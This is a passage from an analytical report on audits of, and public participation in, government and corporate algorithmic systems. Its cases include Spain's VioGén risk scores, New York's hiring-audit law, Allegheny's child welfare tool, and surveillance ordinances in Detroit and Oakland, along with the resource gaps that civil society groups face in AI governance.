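The statistical half of the audit was weaker because the ministry refused access to VioGén's data. Eticas instead used public court records on 126 women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 after going to the police. It counted the 71 women who had no protection order as cases in which the system had failed to recognise the danger. But as Eticas acknowledged, judges grant protection orders, so the records show the combined result of the score and the judge's decision.

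It also reported that women without children were "systematically" given lower risk scores. Among the women killed, 48 of the 100 mothers had received protection, compared with 6 of the 21 women without children. At the mothers' rate, about 10 of those 21 would have had protection, so the finding depends on about four women. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. It justifies asking for the full data but does not establish discrimination.

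Eticas asked for the data in November 2022 under Spain's transparency law. The ministry offered a descriptive report on VioGén and refused the rest, arguing among other things that even anonymised records could reveal who the women were. Eticas appealed to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, which reviews such refusals. The council's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023) recounts the ministry's reply, which referred to a "supposed" external audit and said the ministry could not assess where the audit's data came from or how reliable its results were. That answer is frustrating because the ministry held the better data. The council partly upheld the appeal in August 2023, nine months after the request.

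In *Ana Vázquez insta al Gobierno a realizar una auditoría externa* (2023), Partido Popular, the main opposition party, also urged the government to commission an external audit. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Star, reported that the government still refused to open the algorithm to outside auditors.

Some later changes to VioGén match the audit's complaints. Eticas had criticised the lowest risk level, "not appreciated", which the system gave to about 45 per cent of cases. The 2025 version dropped that level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. Police must now also tell each woman her risk level. The women and lawyers had complained in 2022 that the questionnaire undervalued psychological abuse and newer forms of harassment,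 such as stalking through social media. On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced new indicators that include digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026).

There is little evidence that the audit caused any of this. The head of VioGén told Spain's Congress of Deputies on 21 March 2022, less than two weeks after Eticas published the audit, that engineers were already building VioGén 2. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the newest indicators follow the ministry's study of dozens of killings and attempted killings, and the next government will have to introduce them. The audit may have influenced the details, but the ministry has not credited it with any of them.

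### Evidence that users collect themselves

Users can audit a system most easily when they can try it repeatedly and see the result. In September 2020, people noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping tool seemed to select white faces over black ones. They posted tall images with a black face at one end and a white face at the other, swapped the positions and checked which face appeared in the preview. Thousands of people repeated the experiment, which anyone could do in a minute.

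Twitter had checked the tool for bias before launch and found none. The users' complaints were anecdotal, and some of their examples were probably flukes, but they persuaded the company to do a proper study. Its researchers found a 4 per cent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over black people, and an 8 per cent departure in favour of women over men. In May 2021 Twitter largely stopped cropping photos this way, a decision made easier because it could manage without the tool.

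In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to make such audits more systematic. They gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining Perspective API, Google's model for spotting abusive comments. Each person rated a small set of comments. The tool then used other people's ratings to estimate how that person would judge thousands more, and showed where the model's ratings differed from these estimates. Participants wrote reports on the problems they found.

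The 17 participants rediscovered faults that experts had already documented and raised some that had received less attention. For instance, the model missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. This suggests that ordinary users can add to an expert audit, though the sample was small and the participants relied on a tool the researchers had built. Google does not appear to have announced any change in response.

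Most applicants for a job or a benefit are in a worse position than Twitter's users. They submit one application and get one answer, and they can't resubmit it under a different name or age to see what changes. They may not know that software was involved.

### New York's task force on automated decisions

In 2018 New York City set up what was probably the first official task force in the United States on government use of automated decision systems. An earlier version of the bill that created it would have required city agencies to publish the source code of their algorithms. The version that passed instead asked a group of officials, academics and advocates to recommend how the city should handle such systems, including how people harmed by them could get redress.

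The law gave the members no power to demand information from agencies. In April 2019 two of them, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, told the elected council that the task force had received no information about the systems the city was using. City officials were concerned about security and privacy, and some systems belonged to the police. But the members still had to propose rules for systems they knew mainly from news reports and their own research.

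The task force published its final report in November 2019 without having audited any automated systems. The report made general recommendations about managing and reporting on such systems, and the mayor responded in a limited way by creating a post for an algorithms officer the same month.

A 2022 law requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, which gives residents a list the task force never had. But state auditors found that the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city answered that its March report had documented a record number of tools, but nobody can tell from that list which tools the agencies left out.

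### A hiring-audit law with no seat for applicants

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required companies that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

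Job applicants have no part in this process. The employer chooses the auditor, and the law sets the questions. Nobody has to ask applicants what went wrong for them, and the audit does not cover age or disability. Employers must tell applicants that a tool will assess them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also mentions a right to opt out by requesting a different selection process, but under the city's rules employers don't have to provide one. The law also does not forbid employers from continuing to use a tool with poor results.

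In the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would, to see how many complied with New York City's law on disclosing AI in hiring. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Posted audits were often hard to find. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes the researchers as calling the search "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating".

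The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company that says its recruiters consider the score alongside everything else does not have to publish an audit. The study called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish a company that is exempt from one that is breaking the law. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with bad results did not publish them.

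The city's consumer and worker protection department relies largely on complaints to enforce the law. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports a total of two over two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because an applicant who gets a rejection email has no way to know whether a person or a program made the decision.

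Complaining was also difficult. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, operators sent 75 per cent of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes could make the law work better, but applicants would still have no say in what an audit examines.

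### Testing a framework for involving people

ECNL, the non-profit with a member on the EU's AI Act Advisory Forum, has tried to make participation more effective by giving organisers a method, the Framework for Meaningful Engagement. It developed the framework between 2022 and 2025 with SocietyInside and more than 300 people and groups. According to ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, organisers should have a purpose that serves more than the developer, run a fair process that starts early, and make the results visible, including by telling participants what happened to their input.

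ECNL tested the framework with the chat platform Discord on tools for keeping teenagers safe online, and with the city of Amsterdam on "scan bikes" that use image recognition to survey public spaces. ECNL reports that involving residents in Amsterdam led to concrete changes and more trust that the city would act on feedback. It published a revised framework in November 2025.

The results are encouraging, but ECNL was assessing its own method, and both organisers had volunteered. Two pilots without a comparison group can't show how much of the change came from the framework. A project that participants want to stop would be a harder test. Amsterdam had already met several of the conditions with Smart Check by consulting before testing, explaining the model in detail and changing it in response, but the Participation Council had no way to prevent the pilot.

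### What gets a response

Criticism is much harder to dismiss when auditors have access to the system. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for Smart Check's code and documents, and the city handed everything over at once. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this to the city's confidence that it had built a fair system. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Spain's interior ministry could offer Eticas the same arrangement, which would address much of the ministry's concern that victims could be identified.

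A legal right of access to records helps when an agency is unwilling to cooperate, but it is slow. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's transparency body gave the interior ministry ten days to hand over records of VioGén's technical faults. Outsiders can use such records to decide what to complain about, but the ministry still decides whether to repair anything.

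Publication on its own seems to do little. New York employers' audits are public, but applicants barely use them, and the ministry dismissed the findings Eticas published. Press attention adds pressure and probably helped at Twitter, but its effect in the welfare cases is easier to overstate. Rotterdam used its welfare fraud model only from 2017 to 2021, according to *Rotterdam Risk Score*, so it had stopped before Lighthouse Reports published its investigation in 2023. The Pulitzer Center story nevertheless says that the investigation eventually forced the city to suspend the model. Rotterdam's own court of audit had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results.

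The clearest case of a system being forced to stop came from a court. The Dutch government had used SyRI, a secret system for detecting welfare fraud, despite objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, its official legal adviser. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) recounts how civil rights groups sued and a court in The Hague banned the system in 2020. The government could overrule the authority's and the Council's advice, despite their expertise and standing, but not the court's decision. New York's department, by contrast, can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day but has mostly failed to find violations, so legal power is of little use to applicants if the regulator does not look for them.

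In *Beyond the Façade* (2025), the human rights lawyer Jonathan van Geuns argues that audits absorb criticism unless they can halt a system, and that affected communities should hold that power. Twitter's retreat and the variables Amsterdam removed show that audits sometimes work without the power to halt a system. But he is right that giving up the system is the most important change and the one an audited body is least likely to make voluntarily.

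Stopping a system also means returning to the process it was meant to replace. Amsterdam had tested its caseworkers for comparison and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. This did not surprise Van der Vliet, who had always said, as had her colleagues, that the existing process discriminated. The city promised a report on caseworker bias but has postponed it several times.

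## Public hearings on government algorithms in Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland

Amsterdam's Participation Council demanded in writing that the city stop its welfare model, so the demand stayed on record even though the city rejected it. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argue that such demands usually disappear from official records. They read 22 documents about three American cases: a child welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; police face recognition in Detroit; and police surveillance tools in Oakland, California.

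Pandey and Saxena's explanation starts with how agencies prove that they consulted people, which is by citing records such as the number of meetings, the attendance and the comments sorted by theme. Officials choose these categories before anyone speaks. Somebody can record and fix a complaint that the score takes too long to load, but a demand not to score families at all fits no category, so it disappears or becomes one more opinion to weigh. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's work on how states simplify societies in order to administer them. They don't think it requires bad faith, and they expect more detailed records to filter people's input in the same way.

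### One sentence, coded five ways

Pandey and Saxena coded every document under five headings. They demonstrate the method on a passage from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), which begins "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and later mentions six project meetings.

| Category | What the coders looked for | What they found in the passage |
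|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Who speaks, and whether as a quotation, paraphrase or number | The county is the subject; no family appears |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed | "Priority" and a count of meetings |
| Decision language | The reasons for decisions | None here; elsewhere, accuracy |
| Structural position | Where the public's views appear | A prominent place, but with no views in it |
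| Absence markers | What people said elsewhere that the document omits | What anyone said at the meetings |

The county wrote that three of the meetings collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders", but Pandey and Saxena's quotation leaves out the funders, whose mention would have supported their argument. It also leaves out the next sentence, about three open meetings to which the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The county then claims that feedback influenced the project throughout, but gives no example. Pandey and Saxena's reading mostly holds, because a parent still couldn't learn from the passage what anyone had asked for or what the county had changed.

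Allegheny County answered the question "Has the local community been involved in the decision to use the AFST?" with a list of meetings. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a county-commissioned evaluation, describes the community meetings as part of an effort to inform outsiders about the county's decision. So at least some of the meetings were on the informing rung of Arnstein's ladder.

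### Allegheny's child welfare score

Since August 2016, staff at Allegheny's child welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that a judge will remove a child from the home within two years. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 or more makes investigation the default if the household includes a child under 16, though supervisors regularly override that default.

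The tool's data include jail bookings and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. A family that pays for private therapy leaves no such record, which is one reason critics say the tool treats poverty as a danger to children. The county responds to part of this criticism in its FAQ, saying that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them.

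Professionals clearly dominated the meetings. Pandey and Saxena found no affected families among the participants in any of the documents, but this slightly overstates their absence. Hornby Zeller Associates list "consumer groups" among the attendees, and these presumably included people who used the county's services. Half of the dozen people the evaluators interviewed after the launch worked for the child welfare office, and the rest came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. These outsiders generally liked the presentations, although one pointed out that the content had not changed in two years. The judge said she lacked the knowledge to examine the algorithm but trusted the people presenting it.

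Pandey and Saxena also claim that the discussion at the meetings was about data ownership. The same evaluation shows that people also asked whether the tool might maintain or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities. Presenters answered that it could reduce staff members' implicit bias, and the county left race out of the model. The evaluation contains no separate answer about poverty.

The county's ethical reviewers, Dare and Gambrill (2017), wrote in *Ethical Analysis* that it was naive to suppose people weren't already drawing negative conclusions about poor parents, and asked whether the tool would do worse than existing practice. That comparison is sensible if the county is going to screen families either way, but it does little to answer someone who thinks the county should spend the money on helping families instead.

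Dare and Gambrill's case also depends on what happens after a high score. They compared the tool with predictive policing, where biased records of past stops can lead to more stops, but were less worried about Allegheny because a high score there leads to a closer look at the family and to interventions meant to help. But when the researcher Logan Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups in 2022, the 35 participants, including parents, lawyers and social workers, were mostly negative about such tools. They thought that the tools reinforced the agencies' punitive role, that the money would do more good if it went directly to families, and that affected families should have more say.

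The county listed all these objections in its 2024 paper and wrote that the concerns "did not appear justified". That paper seems to be one of the 22 documents, and it does not fit the theory well. The county recorded an objection to the whole idea, disagreed with it and kept the tool.

Some evidence supported the county's position. In one before-and-after study, the gap between black and white children's investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of its three authors had helped design the tool, but a Stanford evaluation using a different method also found smaller racial gaps. Pandey and Saxena cite research in which the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent, which staff reduced to 9 per cent. These findings are compatible because the before-and-after study compares staff decisions with and without the tool, while the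 research Pandey and Saxena cite compares staff using the tool with the tool alone. Neither comparison is enough to decide whether the county should score families.

The county's next predictive tool, which Pandey and Saxena did not examine, is a better example of the trap. This time the Allegheny County Department of Human Services consulted families, and it wrote in *Community Engagement* (2020) that "All input was incorporated into the development process". It could hardly have incorporated advice not to build the tool, so either nobody gave that advice or the department did not count it as input.

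The "structural position" category is less reliable. *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), from the county's Department of Human Services, describes a newer programme that uses a predictive model and language models. It summarises stakeholder meetings in Appendix A, which Pandey and Saxena would take as a sign that the county treats the public's views as peripheral. But the details of how the model works are also in an appendix, Appendix B, and that does not suggest the county considers the model peripheral.

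The county still uses the family screening tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In 2023, while the US Justice Department was reportedly looking into possible discrimination against disabled parents, the county told reporters that it knew of no concerns about its disability-related data from past research or "community feedback" (Fortune, 2023). If few disabled parents attended the meetings, the lack of complaints shows very little. The ACLU had asked the county and the tool's designers to comment on a critical analysis but received no reply.

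On 31 March 2026, a federal judge allowed the Hackneys, a disabled couple whose daughter Allegheny County had taken, to proceed with their lawsuit (WPXI, 2026). The family's lawyers say a caseworker told the parents that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals. The county maintains that caseworkers don't see the algorithm's score once an investigation begins. The lawsuit may reveal more than community meetings could, because the family can demand documents and question the caseworker under oath.

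### Detroit's contract renewal and emergency exception

Detroit's police began using face recognition with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses, under a 2017 contract with DataWorks Plus. According to Pandey and Saxena, the city signed the contract without public input or the council's approval. Opponents then organised for years and spoke at several hearings. On 29 September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate replied, in effect, that crime victims wanted police to have every available tool. The council renewed the contract.

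Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty was describing an injustice in who gets watched, and that the council treated her statement as a preference to weigh against safety. That is a plausible reading of the two quotations, but they come from a news story by the radio station WDET, whose reporter chose them from a longer meeting. The story can't show that no council member answered Petty, or how the city's own record represented her words. The study's comparison table lists "opposition to contract renewal" as something the Detroit record kept and the "non-deployment demand" as something it lost, although people who oppose renewing the contract are also asking the city to stop using the technology.

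The label "absorption without consequence" is also too strong for Detroit. In September 2019, after months of protests demanding a ban on face recognition, the civilian Board of Police Commissioners instead limited it to still images in investigations of violent crimes and home invasions, and prohibited its use on live video. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. The settlement, which a court can enforce for four years, bars police from arresting anyone based on a match alone.

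Campaigners also won a law, the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance. Detroit City Council passed it unanimously on 25 May 2021, according to the Tenth Amendment Center's *Detroit City Council Passes Ordinance to Create Oversight and Transparency* (2021). A department must now publish a report on any new surveillance tool before the council considers it. To approve a tool, the council must find, among other things, that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the tool will not have a disparate impact on any group, according to the City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025).

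The ordinance lets departments use unapproved technology in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. For example, if someone kidnaps a child and a neighbouring force offers a device that can find the kidnapper's phone, the police can't wait a month for a hearing. But the exception might cover much more than that. According to BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology but is it enough*, the ordinance did not define "exigent circumstances" and let the police deal with these cases behind closed doors. Petty, an early supporter of the law, called this "a predictable slippery slope". A safer clause would allow such use only for immediate threats to life, end the permission after a few days, and require a public report afterwards.

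Two years later, BridgeDetroit reported that the law had "largely failed to create oversight". Police tools had multiplied, and advocates blamed both loopholes and missing data. Departments do follow the ordinary procedure at least some of the time, and the police have not declared everything an emergency. In City of Detroit's *Surveillance Technology Specification Report* (2025), the police asked the council to approve a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate phones. The transport department filed a report on bus cameras the same year, according to City of Detroit's *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents*. These filings show that departments ask for permission, but not whether the council ever refuses it.

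Petty also told BridgeDetroit that she was "beyond exhausted" by the fight for transparency. Pandey and Saxena treat this as evidence of a separate harm, in which officials wear down people's ability to act politically by repeatedly collecting their testimony without answering it. This harm may well exist, but one campaigner's remark isn't enough to distinguish it from the tiredness that follows any long campaign, including a successful one. Interviews with people who had received a proper answer and still lost would be a better test.

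### Oakland's privacy commission

Oakland is the most hopeful case in the study. After residents fought a planned surveillance centre at the city's port, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. A 2018 ordinance required the commission and the council to review surveillance tools before the city could acquire them. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the change in *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies*. The council may approve a tool only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected.

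Pandey and Saxena compare the grammar of Oakland's ordinance with that of Allegheny's FAQ. In the FAQ, community engagement is something the county produces, whereas in the ordinance it is something the council must have before it can act. The contrast is real, but some of it arises because FAQs describe what an organisation has done, while laws impose duties. An Oakland leaflet about the commission might read much like Allegheny's FAQ.

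They credit Oakland's "partial escape" from the trap to four conditions: a binding power to refuse, written into law in advance; an oversight body independent of the police; a burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool; and yearly reporting. However, the power to refuse belongs to the council. The ordinance stops the police from buying cameras without the council's approval, but it lets the council approve cameras that the commission opposes.

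The commission also depended on the police for information. Its nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to chase missing records. In 2021 the privacy group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had broken the ordinance by failing to provide documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the problem in Oakland shifted from whether the city would acknowledge objections to whether it would obey its own law.

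Their Oakland documents end in 2024, before the commission voted 4 to 2 in October 2025 against a proposed contract with Flock Safety, which makes automated licence plate readers. The commission was concerned about who might get the data (Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025)). Two commissioners resigned shortly before a council committee took up the contract in November, and one of them sued the police, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*. About 200 people signed up to speak at the hearing, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. The speakers were split, and the committee tied 2 to 2, which blocked the contract for the moment.

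Another committee then fast-tracked the blocked contract, and in December the full council approved a two-year deal worth about $2 million by 7 votes to 1, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025).

Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists the conditions the council attached: a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, approval by two officials for any new data-sharing, quarterly independent audits, and a new call for bids within 18 months. These conditions largely address the commission's objections, so its advice probably had some influence. The tied committee vote may have had more influence, because Councilmember Rowena Brown, unlike the commissioners, had a vote to trade. She had voted no in committee, but only her colleague Carroll Fife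 voted no in December.

The commission still meets. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists nine seats, two of them vacant, and the draft minutes in its *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026) show five members voting at the June 2026 meeting. The commission approves tools as well as opposing them. In April 2026 it sent the council a police report with a favourable recommendation that repeated the ordinance's test almost word for word (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026)). Members had asked how often police used the tool and who authorised it, so the vote involved some scrutiny. But the test's wording is easy to repeat, which gives some support to Pandey and Saxena's worry that a legal test can turn into paperwork.

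### Whether Oakland supports the theory

The Oakland case supports the broad claim that people need legal authority to constrain an agency, but it counts against the narrower claim that official records omit demands not to deploy a system. The City of Oakland's comment page preserves messages urging the council to "vote NO" on Flock and follow the commission's advice, and the commission's vote against the contract is also an official record. Council members could read these objections but were free to overrule them, and they approved the contract.

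Oakland has also rejected a technology outright. In 2019, after the commission backed the idea, the council banned city departments from using face recognition. The commission needed the council's votes, but the ban is strong evidence that a demand not to deploy a technology can succeed through the official process.

The theory can also explain almost any result. If a refusal is missing from the record, the explanation is that it was filtered out. If it is recorded but loses the vote, officials turned it into a mere preference. If the law requires officials to listen and they ignore it, the trap has moved. Pandey and Saxena say they would give up the argument if someone found a co-design project that made a public AI system truly accountable without outside legal authority, and they know of none. But such a project would test whether legal authority is necessary, not whether refusals are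 filtered out of records.

A direct test would be to count the demands to stop using an algorithm in full hearing transcripts and check how many appear in the official summary. Researchers could try this with Canada's AI consultation, because Canada published both the raw answers and a machine-assisted summary of them.

Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases because they differed, which is a good way to develop a theory but can't show how common the pattern is. Both coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't publish a measure of how often they had agreed. They acknowledge that judging what a document leaves out is especially difficult and that future work needs firmer rules. Documents also can't show why officials acted as they did. Detroit's council may not have understood Petty's point, or it may have understood it but cared more about crime.

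Detroit and Oakland both require a council vote and a finding that benefits outweigh costs. Pandey and Saxena present the emergency exception as the flaw in Detroit's law, but they mention in their introduction that Oakland's law has one too. The clearest legal difference is Oakland's independent commission, but two cities are too few to separate its effect from that of local politics.

### Refusals, amendments and who checks them

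By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed some version of these surveillance ordinances, according to research that Pandey and Saxena cite. Their study does not count how often councils refused a tool or approved one with changes. Both numbers would matter, since an ordinance could improve many purchases without stopping any. It might also lead police to drop a weak proposal before a hearing, which voting records would not show.

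The contested cases so far suggest that councils more readily amend proposals than reject them. Oakland added conditions to the Flock contract, and San Diego's police made some concessions before the council let them keep their plate readers in 2025. But these disputes were unusually bitter, and routine approvals attract little attention. Oversight bodies can at least give councils extensive material to consider. Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) reprints three letters the board sent about Flock, drones and other cameras for a single agenda item, the second of which is 36 pages long.

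Conditions also need defending after the vote. In July 2026, when another police surveillance item was before an Oakland council committee, residents complained on the city's comment page that the police wanted more grounds for searching the license plate data, which the residents said covered more than 638 million scans in 2025. Judging whether a change like that weakens the December conditions requires reading the audits, comparing the old and new policies, and pressing the police for whatever is missing, and volunteers do much of this work in Oakland.

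## Why participants lack time, money and information

Oakland's privacy commissioners are volunteers, with no full-time staff to chase missing police records. There are three common explanations for shortages like theirs. One is that outside groups are too small and poor to do more. Another is that pressure for speed leaves organisers little time to listen. The least charitable is that organisers want the legitimacy of having consulted people without letting anyone constrain the result. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* (2024), an essay by Nadia Nadesan, takes this view and compares much participation in AI governance to security theatre, the visible checks that make travellers feel safe without protecting them.

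The right remedy depends on why participants lack time, money and information. Grants help a group that lacks staff, and a later deadline helps an organiser who is rushed, but neither would do much if the organiser doesn't want to be constrained.

### Where the time goes

The law sets some deadlines, as with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but participants also lose time when drafters run late. In January 2023 a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, met to discuss a draft AI treaty that staff had finished only the week before. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the chair expressed regret and did not yet ask for comments on the substance, and the committee asked to receive documents earlier in future. But in *The CoE Convention on AI*, De Capitani expected the same problem at the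 last meeting, in March 2024. The meeting was due to open with a closed drafting session and end with a plenary, so he calculated that civil society would have less than 24 hours to read the revised text.

Governments had used up much of the time themselves. The committee first met in April 2022, but the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU member states gave it a negotiating mandate that November (Hoxtell, 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, and the committee still aimed to finish that year.

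A short deadline is also harder on some participants than others. Two weeks may be enough for a company with several lawyers working on its response, but a federation of volunteer groups can spend most of that time finding out what its members think.

Consulting people late is a separate problem, which a longer comment period doesn't solve. In a discussion recorded in Steele's *Connected Conversation*, Lucia Errandonea of the Spanish project ParticipationAI proposed involving affected people before a public body buys a system, when it can still decide that it doesn't need one. She presented this as a hypothesis to test. Amsterdam's welfare model makes it plausible, because by the time the Participation Council advised the city to stop, doing so meant abandoning two years of work.

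### Lobbying budgets and borrowed experts

Technology firms spend €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. They have the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, 437 of whom have passes to the European Parliament. The figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's analysis of the EU's lobbying register.

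By comparison, EDRi, a network of more than 60 digital rights organisations, has 20 people in its Brussels office, seven of whom work on policy, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is 127 technology lobbyists for each EDRi policy specialist. The ratio exaggerates the gap, because EDRi's members have their own staff, and consumer groups and trade unions also lobby on AI. But the seven policy staff also have to cover spyware, age verification and data protection.

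The size of the industry's lobbying budget depends on who is counted. *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, by Pisonero Hernández, gives a narrower count of €73 million for large technology companies in 2026. Meta's €10 million share is still more than five times the total 2025 income of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which was about €1.8 million according to its *Supporters & finances*.

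Lobbying money pays for people to attend meetings, and companies attend many. Transparency International EU's *Sunny Silicon Valley* found that about 82 per cent of the Commission's high-level lobby meetings on digital issues between November 2014 and November 2018 were with corporate interests. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025 and that big technology companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day. A group that can't attend has less chance to correct what officials hear in these meetings, although the figures don't show that the meetings changed a law.

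EDRi has begun passing some of its funding on to members. Its first call in 2025 drew 14 applications, and six members received between €6,000 and €10,000 each for purposes including running costs. A grant of that size might pay a policy adviser for two or three months, but drafting a law or standard takes years.

Much of the work is unpaid. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a study by master's students in Geneva, draws on interviews with people from six organisations that had taken part in work on the AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty or both. One interviewee said that volunteers did a huge part of the work, and another said that participants generally received no fees. Full-time technical experts cost too much, so the organisations turned to academics, who had limited time.

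Online meetings save travel costs, but several interviewees said that much of the real persuasion happened informally, around in-person meetings. After years of building contacts in Brussels, some campaigners could message parliamentary assistants on WhatsApp. Six interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. The students contacted 17 organisations, and the most overworked may have been among the 11 that did not take part.

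Organisers can be overstretched too, as the chairs of the Code of Practice were. Those who run public panels have to recruit and train the members. At the discussion Steele recorded, one speaker proposed standing panels so that organisers would not have to start again for each decision. This would save work, but a permanent panel might come to see problems the way its organiser does.

### Who pays for the case against using AI

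Funding also affects which arguments get made. In an interview for *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, published by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute said there was plenty of money in India for work on AI safety institutes, guardrails and regulation. But when researchers suggest that policing or welfare may not need AI at all, she said, "people cut you out".

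Verma was describing her own experience in one country, where she thinks national pride in AI makes criticism harder. Funding for critics looks somewhat better in Europe. Members of EDRi's network have campaigned against biometric mass surveillance, and EDRi receives money from foundations including Ford, Open Society and the European AI & Society Fund. It limits corporate donations to 30 per cent of its yearly budget. So some funders will support organisations that oppose particular uses of AI outright, even if Verma is right about the general pattern.

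If she is right, consultations will receive many well-researched submissions on how to make a system safer and few on whether to have it. An official could read all of them fairly and still conclude that hardly anyone with expertise objects to the system itself.

### What participants cannot see

People can't object to a system they don't know about. In a CIVICUS survey, 45 per cent of respondents named secrecy about when and how organisations use AI as an obstacle to holding them to account, and 38 per cent named developers' secrecy about how their systems work. Formal requests for information don't always help. After Argentina created a security unit in 2024 that uses AI to monitor social media, organisations asked for details under freedom of information rules and got no answer, according to the consultant Juan Manuel García.

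A group may know that a police force uses face recognition but be unable to test the software because the vendor treats it as a trade secret. One Nigerian respondent said the country lacked experts who could audit such systems, so campaigners could not credibly challenge the organisations using them. Opening the code would not help these campaigners much unless someone also paid for an auditor.

Closed negotiations can also undo what participants have won in public. One organisation in the study by Ki and colleagues belonged to a coalition that had taken a position on banning mass surveillance, and the European Parliament adopted that position in its version of the AI Act. The final text, which Parliament, the Commission and the member states negotiated in private, left it out. Those talks ended in December 2023 with a 36-hour session, and outsiders could not comment on the compromises reached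 overnight. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the session also severely weakened the duties on providers of general-purpose models.

### How the Council of Europe closed its drafting group

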